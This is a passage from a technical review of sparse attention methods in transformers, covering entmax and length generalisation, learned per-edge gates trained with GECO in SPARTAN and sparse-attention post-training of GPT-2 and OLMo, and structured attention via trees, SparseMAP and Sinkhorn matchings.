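| NAPE | Softmax | 100.0 | 99.5 | 80.2 | 3.0 |
| NAPE | Softmax with the learned multiplier | 100.0 | 99.8 | 85.2 | 21.7 |
| NAPE | Entmax | 100.0 | 99.2 | 66.8 | 9.3 |
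| NAPE | ASEntmax | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 95.3 |

Most of the improvement up to 16,384 tokens came from the position encoding. With NAPE, ordinary softmax answered 80% correctly at 256 times the training length, while no attention function extrapolated far with a rotary encoding. Zeros alone did not help much, since plain entmax did worse than softmax at 16,384 tokens and only slightly better at 65,536. At the longest length, softmax with the learned multiplier reached 21.7%, while entmax with the multiplier reached 95.3%.

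In sorting, the effect of the attention function is easily confused with that of the position encoding. At twice the training length, softmax with NAPE sorted no lists correctly and ASEntmax with NAPE sorted all of them, but softmax with no position encoding sorted 97.6%. At four times the training length, ASEntmax with NAPE did best at 79.7%, compared with 66.2% for plain entmax without an encoding and 46.6% for softmax without one. Every method failed at eight times the training length.

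The clearest evidence that the zeros themselves help models generalise to longer inputs comes from string reversal. At one and a half times the training length, plain entmax reversed 96.1% of strings with ALiBi and 77.1% with no positional encoding, while softmax failed completely in both settings. ASEntmax with NAPE reversed 56.7% of strings at eight times the training length.

Copying goes the other way. With ALiBi, plain entmax fell to 14.6% at eight times the training length, where softmax had 98.8%. ASEntmax did about as well as softmax, after learning negative exponents in every head and so spreading its attention out. The best method at the longest lengths was Scalable-Softmax, which has no zeros. (For plain entmax with NAPE, the paper prints the same series of numbers for copying and for reversing, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake.)

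All of these models have only 2 to 10 million parameters. The researchers report the best result from three random starts and several learning rates, and they usually chose when to stop training by testing on inputs eight times as long as those used in training. The results therefore show how well such models can do, and a model chosen without testing on longer inputs would probably do worse.

### Larger language models

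Vasylenko and colleagues also trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens. On scientific papers of 16,384 tokens, with NAPE in every model, softmax had a perplexity of 12.7, plain entmax 10.1 and ASEntmax 10.0, so almost all of the gain came from the zeros. The multiplier mattered more for finding a single hidden item in a text of that length, where softmax succeeded 0.8% of the time, plain entmax 1.2%, Scalable-Softmax 75.2% and ASEntmax 97.4%.

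With a rotary encoding, all four functions scored zero on that test. Slowing the rotations after training raised softmax to 75.6% and plain entmax to 100%. But the change worsened performance on short texts and roughly doubled the perplexity on one of them.

Gonçalves and colleagues compared softmax and 1.5-entmax in larger models, with a billion parameters. They included texts of up to 32,768 tokens in training, so their tests measure how well the models use long inputs, not whether they handle unfamiliar lengths. The retrieval figures are averages over the 13 tasks of the RULER benchmark. The last column shows results on a classification task that the models had to learn from examples in the prompt.

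| Position encoding | Attention function | Retrieval and tracking, 4,096 tokens | Retrieval and tracking, 32,768 | Learning from examples, 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | Softmax | 51.4 | 27.3 | 38.2 |
| Rotary | Entmax | 49.3 | 23.4 | 39.3 |
| NAPE | Softmax | 48.1 | 36.8 | 46.1 |
| NAPE | Entmax | 54.7 | 39.4 | 62.2 |

With a rotary encoding, which most large language models use, the zeros made retrieval worse at every length. With NAPE, the zeros improved retrieval slightly and learning from examples considerably. Replacing softmax with entmax in an existing design may therefore bring no benefit unless the position encoding also changes. The training method may matter too. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports a similar advantage for ASEntmax on longer inputs, and a larger one with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

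These models used entmax from the start of training. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) instead proposes switching to sparse attention after training, in the last layers of a model that relates images to text. The method removes the smallest attention weights on the assumption that they are noise, which needs to be checked in each model.

### Thresholds without a fixed total

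Entmax weights still sum to one, so a head may still need an attention sink. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling*, drop this rule. They scale every query and key to length 1, so that scores lie between −1 and 1, and set

weight(i, j) = max(score(i, j) − τᵢ, 0)², with τᵢ = β√(2 log((i + 1)/κ) / d).

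The threshold rises with i, the number of tokens the query can attend to. With d = 64 and β = κ = 1, the threshold is 0.27 for 10 tokens, 0.46 for 1,000 and 0.60 for 100,000.

This rate of increase matches how often irrelevant tokens score highly by chance. If their scores behave like random noise with rare extremes, and β is large enough for the amount of noise, each one passes the threshold with a probability of at most κ/(i + 1), so on average no more than κ get through, however long the input is. The method then computes a second set of weights from separate queries and keys and subtracts a fraction of it from the first, which makes some of the resulting weights negative. If the noise in the two sets is independent, the expected number of irrelevant tokens that pass both thresholds shrinks towards zero as the input grows.

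Huang and colleagues trained models with 162 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. Their method set 99% of attention weights to exactly zero and had a loss of 3.119, against 3.120 for softmax. Entmax set 43% to zero and had a loss of 3.194. With the new method, the first token no longer acted as an attention sink. Entmax, however, scored highest on three of four long-document tasks. When a number was hidden in 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text, the new method found it in only 15 of 100 trials and softmax in only 6.

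A row can now be empty, which lets a head switch off, but a head can also have no tokens above the threshold on any input. Such a dead head contributes nothing and gets no gradient to revive it. Huang and colleagues name this risk and the small scale of their experiments as the main limitations.

### Computing the threshold quickly

Softmax is fast on GPUs partly because a program can read the tokens in blocks and add up the denominator as it goes. The entmax threshold τ can't be computed as a running sum, so a program has to estimate it, check whether the weights add up to one and adjust the estimate, reading the keys again for each check. *AdaSplash* (2025) reduced the number of estimates with a faster search and skipped blocks in which every weight is zero.

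Gonçalves and colleagues improved the first guess of the threshold in AdaSplash-2. After rescaling, only scores within 1 of the highest can get nonzero weight. The program counts how many of these scores fall into each of eight equal bins and computes a threshold from the counts. This estimate is less than 1/8 below the true threshold, and one or two corrections usually give the exact value. Finding the threshold still makes the forward pass slower than that of FlashAttention-2, a standard fast program for softmax attention. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, is faster because it can skip every block of zeros.

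Training steps were at least as fast as with FlashAttention-2 when more than about 60% of blocks were empty, and more than twice as fast at the highest sparsity. In the trained models, the share of empty blocks grew with the length of the text. No fully optimised version exists yet for running a trained model, where the repeated passes over the keys are harder to avoid.

### What these functions do not control

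Choosing α does not fix the number of connections, because the model can also change the scale of its scores. Under 1.5-entmax, all five scores in the first table keep some weight. Multiplying the scores by 2 leaves four with nonzero weight, multiplying by 4 leaves three, and multiplying by 10 leaves one. Training can increase or decrease the scale, and the prediction loss still does not penalise connections. Setting α therefore cannot guarantee at most three connections per row, or the fewest that preserve accuracy.

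The functions also treat each row separately. In "the cat sat down", without a causal mask, sparsemax could make all four tokens attend only to "cat", which is not a one-to-one matching. It could also make "cat" and "sat" attend only to each other, which forms a loop, so the result is not a tree. Every row would be as sparse as possible, and no setting of α would prevent either pattern.

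## Learned gates with a penalty on the number of connections

Entmax can cut connections, but it doesn't penalise the model for keeping extra ones. A more direct approach gives every pair of tokens its own on-off gate and penalises the model for each gate it leaves open. Lei and colleagues use such gates in SPARTAN to learn which objects in a scene affect which others. Draye and colleagues, a team that includes all three of SPARTAN's creators, put the same kind of attention layer into language models after their ordinary training.

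### A gate for every pair of tokens

The gate from token j to token i opens at random, with probability

P(gate(i, j) = 1) = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The head then multiplies each softmax weight by its gate:

output(i) = gate(i, 1) · weight(i, 1) · v₁ + … + gate(i, n) · weight(i, n) · vₙ.

The next table shows one possible sample for "down" in "the cat sat down".

| Token | q · k | Probability of opening | Sampled gate | Softmax weight | Weight after the gate |
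|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.087 | 0 |
| cat | 4 | 0.982 | 1 | 0.644 | 0.644 |
| sat | 2 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| down | −2 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Sum | | 2.482 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.881 |

The head does not rescale the remaining weights, so they add up to 0.881 and the output is (1.288, 0.474). If all four gates closed, the head would output zeros and leave the vector for "down" in the residual stream unchanged. The gates therefore let a head attend to nothing when attending would not be useful, which softmax and entmax do not allow.

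The penalty is the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of their probabilities and comes to 2.48 in this row. Unlike the sampled count, this sum changes smoothly with the queries and keys. To estimate how a gate affects the predictions, training uses a form of Gumbel-softmax that computes the output with hard gates and the gradient with soft ones. For gates that are 0 or 1, L0 and L1 penalties are the same, because the number of ones equals their sum. Unlike softmax weights, gates have no fixed total, so this penalty has an effect, and closing one gate does not open another.

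The pressure to close a gate still fades as the gate becomes less likely to open, because the slope of σ falls from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to about 0.01 at a probability of 0.01. Softmax weights have a similar problem, and it matters more there because a weight of 0.01 lets a little information through every time, which later layers can learn to amplify. A gate with a probability of 0.01 is closed in 99 samples out of 100, so the rest of the model has to learn to work without that connection.

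The gate reuses the query and key that produce the softmax weight, so it adds no parameters and an existing model can load its old weights directly. Random gates disturb the model at first. Adding a positive constant inside σ would open nearly all of them at the start, but Draye and colleagues found this unnecessary because their models recovered within a small number of training steps.

### What a closed gate still lets through

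A closed gate blocks a token's value but not the effect of its key. The head computes softmax over all the tokens before applying the gates, so a closed token's score still counts in the denominator. In the example, the gate from "the" is closed, yet deleting "the" would raise the weight on "cat" from 0.644 to 0.705. Every token in the row has the same denominator, so closed tokens can change the size of the head's output but not its direction.

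This effect can be large, because softmax divides q · k by √d and the gate does not. In a head with d = 64, a dot product of −8 gives a gate a 0.03% chance of opening but enters softmax as a score of only −1. Suppose one token has a dot product of 8 and all the others have −8. The open token gets a weight of 0.105 among 64 tokens and 0.014 among 512. The rest of the weight goes to tokens whose gates are closed, so it adds nothing to the output. The head's output therefore shrinks as the text gets longer, unless the model learns larger scores. Gates keep irrelevant values out of the output, but they do not fully prevent dispersion.

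Applying the gates before the softmax would remove tokens with closed gates from the denominator. But the remaining weights would then sum to one, and a row with no open gates would have a denominator of zero, so the head would need another way to switch off.

### Closing gates until the loss reaches a target

A fixed price per edge is hard to choose, since a low one leaves attention dense and a high one ruins the predictions. Both papers instead use GECO, a method that Rezende and Viola published in 2018 for training a different kind of neural network. It sets a target τ for the prediction loss and looks for the fewest open gates that meet it:

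minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ.

Training works with a single expression,

expected number of open gates + λ · (loss − τ),

and alternates between adjusting the model to lower it and adjusting the multiplier λ to raise it. While the loss is above the target, λ grows and accuracy dominates. Once the loss falls below the target, λ shrinks, open gates become relatively more expensive, and the model closes some of them until the loss is back at the target. With OLMo's target of 2.29, a loss of 2.27 leaves room to close more gates, while a loss of 2.31 shifts the effort back to prediction.

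Lei and colleagues start with a large λ, so SPARTAN learns to predict before it prunes edges. The number of edges rises early in training and then falls. During the training of OLMo, the loss jumped after about 100,000 steps, and the sparsity penalty weakened automatically until the model had recovered.

GECO removes the need to guess the penalty weight, but someone still has to choose the target loss, τ. A target close to the dense model's loss makes training slow, and a looser one speeds it up but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Because the target applies to the average loss, a model could meet it while getting worse on rare inputs that need many connections, provided it did slightly better elsewhere.

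### Counting paths between objects

SPARTAN is a world model, which predicts what a scene will look like a moment later. Each token represents an object, and an open gate is meant to show that one object is affecting another at that moment. With several layers, an object can also have an indirect effect, so Lei and colleagues count paths instead of single edges. If A₁ to A_L are the gate matrices of L layers, the number of paths from object j to object i is entry (i, j) of

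(A_L + I) × … × (A₁ + I),

where the identity matrix I stands for the residual stream, which lets each object keep its own information from one layer to the next.

Suppose the only open gate in the first layer of a two-layer model leads from a ball to a paddle, and the only one in the second leads from the paddle to the score. The product has an entry of 1 from ball to score, although neither layer connects them directly. Leaving aside each object's path to itself, these two gates create three paths, and SPARTAN's penalty counts all three. The penalty for language models adds up the gates layer by layer, so it does not count indirect paths.

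Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN in three settings. The first is a version of the video game Pong with a ball, two paddles and a score. The paddles always follow the ball, but the ball depends on a paddle only when they collide. The second, CREATE, is a two-dimensional physics simulation in which balls bounce off walls and one another, climb ladders and get fired from cannons. The third uses recordings of real traffic from Waymo, a self-driving car company. A scene has about 50 vehicles and 800 map lines, and the model has to predict where one car will go over the next nine seconds.

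The comparison includes an ordinary transformer and a model that learns one fixed graph for all situations. To get a graph from the ordinary transformer, Lei and colleagues kept only attention weights above a threshold, chosen to match the true graph as closely as possible. This favours the transformer, since nobody would know the true graph in practice. Graph error is the number of edges that must be added or removed to reach the true graph. For traffic, the true graph comes from human labels, which they describe as subjective.

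| Measure | Model | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | SPARTAN | 8.60 | 246.6 | 0.52 |
| | Ordinary transformer | 8.83 | 265.5 | 0.51 |
| | Fixed graph | 11.36 | 277.4 | not tested |
| Graph error | SPARTAN | 1.51 | 1.17 | 6.84 |
| | Ordinary transformer | 6.37 | 6.29 | 10.6 |
| | Fixed graph | 5.42 | 8.77 | not tested |
| Change in prediction error when irrelevant objects disappear | SPARTAN | 24.5% | 28.6% | 13.9% |
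| | Ordinary transformer | 1,140.2% | 138.2% | 32.8% |
| | Fixed graph | 22.2% | 73.6% | not tested |

SPARTAN predicted about as well as the ordinary transformer and recovered much more accurate graphs in the two simulations. In one Pong scene, for example, the transformer's graph showed the score influencing the ball. A model can therefore predict well while its attention gives a poor picture of what affects what. In traffic, SPARTAN attended mostly to vehicles in neighbouring lanes that were moving in the same direction. A rule based on distance would have failed there, because some relevant vehicles were far ahead and some irrelevant ones were close by but moving in the opposite direction.

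### Removing irrelevant objects

The last three rows of the table show the results of a robustness test. Lei and colleagues removed every object that had no causal influence on the one being predicted and measured how much the prediction error changed. A model that used only real causes would be unaffected. The ordinary transformer's error changed about 47 times as much as SPARTAN's in Pong, about five times as much in CREATE and more than twice as much in traffic.

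In traffic, a transformer that attends only to the nearest objects changed by 25.5%, compared with 13.9% for SPARTAN, so part of SPARTAN's benefit came from attending to fewer objects and part from choosing them well. An earlier study that trained models on scenes with irrelevant vehicles removed had reached 22%. The fixed graph did slightly better than SPARTAN in Pong, where the same objects nearly always interact, but much worse in CREATE, where the interactions keep changing.

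SPARTAN's changes of 14% to 29% are still well above zero. Some of its edges are wrong, which lets irrelevant objects affect the prediction. The softmax denominator may also contribute, because removing an object changes the size of a head's output even when the object's gate was closed. The results do not separate these two causes.

### Adapting to new rules from five examples

Lei and colleagues also changed the rules of the simulated worlds, for example by adding gravity to half of the Pong field or making balls go down ladders instead of up. SPARTAN represents each change as an extra token, and the token's gates show which objects the change affects. Given five short recordings from a changed world, SPARTAN searches for the token that best fits them.

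It had the lowest error of the three models, both for changes it had seen in training and for new ones. On familiar changes, it often did as well with five recordings as when it was told which change applied. The new changes in Pong combined familiar ones, such as gravity and a different bounce. In CREATE, the number of objects changed as well.

This experiment is weaker evidence for sparse attention than the robustness test. SPARTAN adapted by adjusting a token, whereas the ordinary transformer adapted by training its parameters further, which is harder with five examples. The fixed-graph model used the same kind of token search as SPARTAN and did worse, but it is not a transformer. Comparing SPARTAN with a dense transformer that also adapted through tokens would have isolated the effect of the gates. The token search is also limited, because a completely new behaviour, such as a ball that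 teleports, may not correspond to any token the model can find.

All of these results depend on having the scene divided into objects beforehand. In the simulations, Lei and colleagues supplied the exact outline of every object and encoded each one separately. The traffic data came as a list of vehicles and map lines. A gate between two objects is easy to interpret because a person already knows what the objects are. Lei and colleagues also do not prove that the method finds the true graph when the number of objects varies between scenes.

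SPARTAN took substantially longer to train than the dense model on large scenes. On the traffic data, training took up to two weeks on four GPUs for SPARTAN and less than a week for the dense model.

### Sparse attention in existing language models

Text has no agreed list of causes to compare a graph with, so Draye and colleagues asked how many connections a language model needs and whether the remaining ones are easier to analyse. Their paper first appeared in December 2025 as *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, and a later version added several experiments and changed the title. The researchers continued training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and OLMo-7B, with a second loss that kept each model's predictions close to those of the original.

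Both models finished within 0.01 of their target losses. Cutting GPT-2 to 0.22% of its edges therefore raised perplexity by about 2%, and cutting OLMo to 0.44% raised it by about 4%. On standard benchmarks, the sparse OLMo scored close to the original.

The GPT-2 comparison does not control for the sparse model's additional 1.2 million training steps on new text. A dense model with the same extra training might have improved, in which case the performance lost to sparsity would be greater than 2%.

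In a preliminary test on longer texts, Draye and colleagues gave dense and sparse versions of Llama 3.2 1B the same 5 billion tokens of further training, on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its edges. It found a fact hidden in a long text 91.9% of the time, and the dense version did so 91.8% of the time. For a hidden password, the rates were 92.2% for the sparse version and 92.5% for the dense one.

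The percentages in these three experiments are similar, but they correspond to very different numbers of connections, because the same percentage of possible edges means more edges per token when the text is longer. The last column of the next table estimates the average number of open edges per token in one head, assuming the percentages count only edges the causal mask permits.

| Model | Length of text | Share of edges open | Open edges per token in each head |
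|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 tokens | 0.22% | 0.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 tokens | 0.44% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 tokens | about 0.4% | about 16 |

In GPT-2, most tokens attend to nothing in most heads. A method that keeps the top k tokens in every row could not reproduce this, because even k = 1 would keep about 14 times as many edges. At 8,192 tokens, each token still has about 16 edges in every head of every layer, which would be a lot for a person to follow. The three models differ in size and training as well as text length, so the table can't show how the number of edges grows with text length in a single model.

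The gates also removed most of GPT-2's attention sink. In the original model, the share of attention on the first token rises after the early layers and stays high. In the sparse version, that share is noticeable only in the first three layers and is close to zero from the sixth layer on. This would be expected if sinks exist to let heads stay idle, because a gated head can close its gates instead. The softmax weight that used to go to the sink can now go to tokens with closed gates, where it has no effect.

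### Time on the GPU

Each training run used a single H100, a high-end GPU, and took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo. Draye and colleagues chose this setup to match the resources of a typical academic laboratory. For OLMo they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it learns a compact correction to each weight matrix and leaves the original weights unchanged. Two weeks is practical for a model with 7 billion parameters, but leading models are far larger.

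The sparse model is no faster to run, because the GPU still has to compute every dot product to determine which gates are open. A specially written program reached about 45% of the peak speed of an A100, an older GPU, making the program slightly slower than FlashAttention.

### Circuits with fewer parts

Draye and colleagues tested whether the sparse models are easier to analyse by using activation patching to search both versions for circuits. They gave a model two similar prompts with different correct answers, replaced the activations of one component with those from the other prompt, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. They then ranked the components by this drop and counted how many of the top-ranked ones they had to keep to retain 90% of the preference.

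In the simplest task, the input was a sequence of letters followed by an incomplete copy, and GPT-2 had to supply the missing letter. The original model needed 61 of its 144 heads, while the sparse version needed 9. In those 9 heads, each token attended to a single earlier position at a fixed distance, which is the pattern of an induction head.

The other tasks are also standard in this field. In one, the model reads "Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" and has to answer "John". In another, it completes the end year of an event that began in 1363, so it has to choose a number above 63. OLMo had a longer version of the names task and a programming task that required filling in an argument's name in a function's documentation. Across these tasks, the circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

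The reduction in edges is partly a direct result of the method. A 16-token prompt has 19,584 possible edges across GPT-2's 144 heads. If 0.22% of them are open, as on the 64-token texts, only about 43 are available to any circuit. A sparse model would therefore have a smaller circuit than the original even if its remaining edges were no easier to interpret. The clean patterns in the copying task are better evidence of interpretability, since the penalty does not reward any particular pattern.

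Draye and colleagues also studied connections between features in GPT-2. They used cross-layer transcoders, separate networks that replace the MLPs with recognisable features and show how features in one layer affect those in later layers. When the features belong to different tokens, attention must carry the effect, and in a dense model it can travel through dozens of heads at once. Accounting for 90% of such an effect took, on average, 16.1 times fewer edges and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the dense one. Skipping closed gates in the calculation cut the time for one prompt from several hours to several minutes.

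One example uses the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which the model completes with "small". In the sparse model, five heads carry 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer, and all five pass information directly from the word "large" to the last token. In the original model, more than forty heads carry the same share. Features for "large" and "opposite" determine the keys of the sparse model's five heads, and features for quoted text determine their queries. The heads' value and output matrices then turn the representation of "large" into one of "small".

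Those explanations depend on the transcoders, which reproduce the model only approximately. Each explanation also covers a single prompt, and Draye and colleagues averaged their feature results over just ten prompts. The tasks are short and have simple answers, and researchers already had a good idea of how models solve most of them. Nobody has yet used the method to explain a behaviour that wasn't already understood.

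In a separate experiment, Draye and colleagues trained the two-digit addition model from scratch, with a fixed penalty and no target for the loss. The sparse version of this model looks up the digits and then the carry. It is an open question whether a large language model trained with gates from the beginning would develop equally tidy procedures.

### A different model from the original

Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the sparse GPT-2 and the original on the tasks with names and years. Only about 40–50% were the same, so the sparse model is not simply a pruned copy. The paper does not report how much overlap would occur by chance, which depends on how many heads were compared. If each list had 20 of the 144 heads, for example, random lists would overlap by about 14%.

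Individual edges matched much less between the two models. For each head, Draye and colleagues compared the open edges in the sparse version with the same number of highest-weighted edges in the original. About 5–10% of the edges were in both sets, compared with 2–5% when they paired heads at random. The two models make very similar predictions, but the sparse one mostly passes information along different edges.

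Draye and colleagues regard the dense circuits as needlessly spread out, and they intend their method to reorganise them through training. That is reasonable if people then use the sparse model, because the circuits they have studied are the ones that produce its answers. It does not work for inspecting an existing model. If the original GPT-2 had a hidden flaw, the sparse version might lack it or produce the same behaviour through different circuits, so a clear circuit in one model would be only a hypothesis about the other.

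*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) avoids this problem by using Edge Pruning, which instead puts gates on the connections between components, such as the one from an early head to a later MLP. The method trains only the gates, with the aim of preserving the model's behaviour on a task, so the result describes the original model. But the gates don't simplify that model. If it spreads a task over sixty heads, an accurate circuit has to include them all.

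### Related work in 2026

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the experiments with SPARTAN or with language models. Several projects have used similar gates for other purposes. In *Using Sparse Transformers as World Models to Improve Generalization*, Ebersberger (2025) developed a transformer with a sparsity penalty for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Ebersberger designed it for environments where objects seldom interact.

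*GRACE* (2026) looks for causes in data that change over time, such as readings from a set of sensors. It has one gate for each possible pair of cause and effect, so it learns a single graph for the whole dataset rather than one for each input. The gates take values between 0 and 1, but GRACE stretches that range slightly, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, which makes exact zeros and ones common. The gates also start mostly closed, and an edge opens during training only if it is useful. A pretrained language model could hardly start that way, because closing most of its gates at once would destroy its predictions.

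*Do-JEPA* (2026) shows that learned gates can be a poor guide to causes. It trains a world model with gates between objects on an artificial system whose true edges are known. One measure of the gates' accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen true edge has a higher gate value than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The score was 0.975 when training included labels showing when each object began to affect another, but only 0.624 without them. The gates on true edges were almost fully open in both cases, but the average gate on pairs that played no part in an event was 0.465 without labels, compared with 0.053 with them. Some of those pairs are real connections that were not in use at the time. The model without labels predicted direct effects slightly better, with an error of 0.0129 compared with 0.0134, so its prediction error would not have revealed that its graph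 was wrong.

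## Constraints that tie entries together: matchings, trees and known graphs

Entmax and learned gates can remove any edge, but they do not control the pattern the remaining edges form. Enforcing a pattern is easy if the right edges are known in advance, harder if the edges must form an unknown tree, and harder still if they must form a one-to-one matching. Methods exist for all three cases, though many guarantee only that the attention matrix is an average of valid patterns. Several cannot be used in large language models because of the causal mask.

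### A graph known in advance

If people already know which tokens should interact, the model can set every other score to minus infinity before the softmax, as a causal mask does. *Graphically Structured Diffusion Models* (Weilbach, Harvey and Wood, 2022) does this for problems such as Sudoku and sorting. Its diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a solution remains. Each step runs a transformer with one token for each variable in the problem. Two tokens can attend to each other if an edge joins their variables in a diagram of the problem, or if a single rule covers both variables.

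In Sudoku, the mask lets each cell attend only to itself and to the 20 other cells in its row, column and block, which leaves 26% of the attention matrix. Given 16 filled cells, the model completed the grid correctly 96% of the time. It can still break the rules of Sudoku, because the mask only controls which cells exchange information. A dense diffusion model with the same training time did no better than guessing on larger puzzles. On standard-size puzzles, some of its heads had partly learned the row, column and block pattern.

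Weilbach and colleagues also tried several graphs for sorting 20 numbers. The error quickly fell close to zero whether they connected each position in the sorted list to its neighbours, to all the other positions, or to none of them. Leaving these edges out probably did little harm because information could still travel by other paths. Letting each token attend to 20 random others worked much worse. Keeping only one direction of each edge also worked much worse, and it blocked all information from the intermediate results to the permutation the model had to find. Since information moves one edge per layer, the model also needs enough layers to connect the most distant variables.

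With n tokens and at most m permitted entries per row, attention takes about nm steps instead of n². This reduction can disappear if the graph needs many extra tokens for intermediate results, as it did when the model had to factorise a matrix. That model was trained on matrices with up to 10 rows and columns and still worked on those with up to 200. Besides the mask, this required interchangeable variables to share the same learned embedding.

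Some variables in a causal graph have no causes, but softmax still makes each variable's attention weights sum to one. *A Fixed-Point Approach for Causal Generative Modeling* (2024) starts from a known order of the variables, prevents each variable from attending to itself or to later ones, and drops the requirement that the weights sum to one. A variable without causes can then attend to nothing.

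Masks guarantee exact zeros on every input, including inputs unlike the training data. A penalty on learned gates cannot guarantee this. But apart from token order, ordinary text does not come with a graph of which words should interact.

### Segments and trees

When the right graph is unknown, a model can average over all the permitted ones. Kim and colleagues' structured attention networks do this with a conditional random field, which gives every possible structure a probability based on the scores of its parts. To favour contiguous segments, for example, the field can raise the score whenever two neighbouring tokens are both selected or both left out.

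Suppose selecting "the", "cat", "sat" and "down" multiplies a selection's weight by 1, 4, 1 and 4 respectively, and each pair of neighbouring words that are both selected or both left out multiplies it by 3. There are 16 possible selections, but dynamic programming avoids listing them by building the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones. It works through the sentence from left to right, keeping two running totals.

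| Token | Total weight if not selected | Total weight if selected |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 4 | 16 |
| sat | 28 | 52 |
| down | 136 | 736 |

For "cat", the second total is 4 × (1 + 3 × 1) = 16. The last row adds up to 872, the weight of all 16 selections. A similar pass from right to left gives the weight of everything after each token. For "sat", this is 13 if the token is selected. The probability of selecting "sat" is therefore 52 × 13 / 872 = 0.78. Its own score alone would give 0.5, but the probability is higher because both of its neighbours are likely to be selected.

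These probabilities are exact, and the number of steps grows linearly with the length of the text. But the passes process the text one token at a time, so they suit GPUs less well than ordinary attention does.

For trees, *Learning Structured Text Representations* (2017) uses the matrix-tree theorem to compute the probability that one word is the parent of another, and uses this probability as the attention weight. The computation is exact and takes roughly n³ steps for n words, but the resulting matrix is generally dense because it averages over all trees.

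Under a causal mask, the tree constraint adds almost nothing. If every token after the first takes information from exactly one earlier token, no loop can form and the result is always a tree. The rows are therefore independent, and the exact probabilities are ordinary softmax weights over the earlier tokens. The mask also forbids many grammatical trees, such as the one for "the cat sat down", where "the" attaches to the later word "cat".

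*SparseMAP* (2018) avoids dense averages by extending sparsemax from single tokens to whole structures. Let s contain the scores of all possible edges, and let μ be any weighted average of permitted patterns, with each pattern written as ones and zeros. SparseMAP chooses the μ that maximises

s · μ − ½‖μ‖²,

where ‖μ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The answer usually mixes only a few structures, and it is a single structure if one scores far enough above the rest. In experiments on parsing, the number of trees in the mixture adapted to how ambiguous the sentence was.

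The method only needs to call, repeatedly, a program that finds the best structure, so it also works for matchings, where summing over all patterns is intractable. *LP-SparseMAP* (2020) relaxes the constraint to extend the method to problems where even the best structure is hard to find. Speed is the obstacle for large models, because every head would have to run such a search on every input.

### Matchings by repeated rescaling

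Most neural networks that learn matchings use Sinkhorn's algorithm, which dates from 1964. It takes the exponentials of the scores, then alternates between dividing each row by its sum and dividing each column by its sum. The exponentials and the first row division together are softmax. In this example, two tokens attend to each other and themselves, and the exponentials are 8 and 2 in the first row and 1 and 1 in the second.

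| Step | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row sums | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8, 2 | 1, 1 | 10, 2 | 9, 3 |
| Round 1, rows | 0.800, 0.200 | 0.500, 0.500 | 1, 1 | 1.300, 0.700 |
| Round 1, columns | 0.615, 0.286 | 0.385, 0.714 | 0.901, 1.099 | 1, 1 |
| Round 2, rows | 0.683, 0.317 | 0.350, 0.650 | 1, 1 | 1.033, 0.967 |
| Round 2, columns | 0.661, 0.328 | 0.339, 0.672 | 0.989, 1.011 | 1, 1 |
| Round 3, rows | 0.668, 0.332 | 0.335, 0.665 | 1, 1 | 1.004, 0.996 |
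| Round 3, columns | 0.666, 0.333 | 0.334, 0.667 | 0.999, 1.001 | 1, 1 |

The matrix approaches 2/3 on the diagonal and 1/3 elsewhere. This limit is doubly stochastic, meaning that each row and each column sums to one. The matrix of a one-to-one matching, called a permutation matrix, is also doubly stochastic, but its entries are all 0 or 1. Rescaling cannot produce a permutation matrix here, because multiplying a row or column by a positive number never turns a positive entry into zero. Rescaling also leaves the product of the diagonal entries divided by the product of the other two unchanged, at (8 × 1)/(2 × 1) = 4. If the final diagonal entries are a, the other two are 1 − a, so (a/(1 − a))² = 4 and a = 2/3.

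Sinkhorn also does not give the exact average over matchings. Two tokens have only two possible matchings, which in this example have weights 8 and 2. The next table shows the share of the result that each method assigns to the one with weight 8.

| Method | These scores | Scores multiplied by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best matching | 1 | 1 |
| Exact average | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Sinkhorn | 0.67 | 0.74 |
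| SparseMAP | 0.85 | 1 |

Larger scores bring Sinkhorn's result closer to a permutation. *Learning Latent Permutations with Gumbel-Sinkhorn Networks* proves that the result converges to the best matching as the temperature falls to zero. At a temperature of 0.1, the diagonal entries in the example would be 0.999. But each round would then remove only about 0.4% of the remaining error, compared with 89% at a temperature of 1, and the gradients would almost vanish. The method therefore trains at a moderate temperature with a limited number of rounds. It adds random noise to the scores, much as Gumbel-softmax does for single choices. After training, an exact assignment algorithm can replace the soft matrix with a true permutation.

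The matching constraint ensures that the output is a valid permutation, but it doesn't correct scores that are wrong on unfamiliar inputs. The paper's sorting network, trained on numbers between 0 and 1, made a mistake in 1% of lists of 120 such numbers and in 4% of lists of 120 numbers between 0 and 1,000. With 80 numbers between 1,000 and 1,001, it made a mistake in every list, probably because it had to separate numbers that differ by a tiny fraction of their size.

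### Doubly stochastic attention

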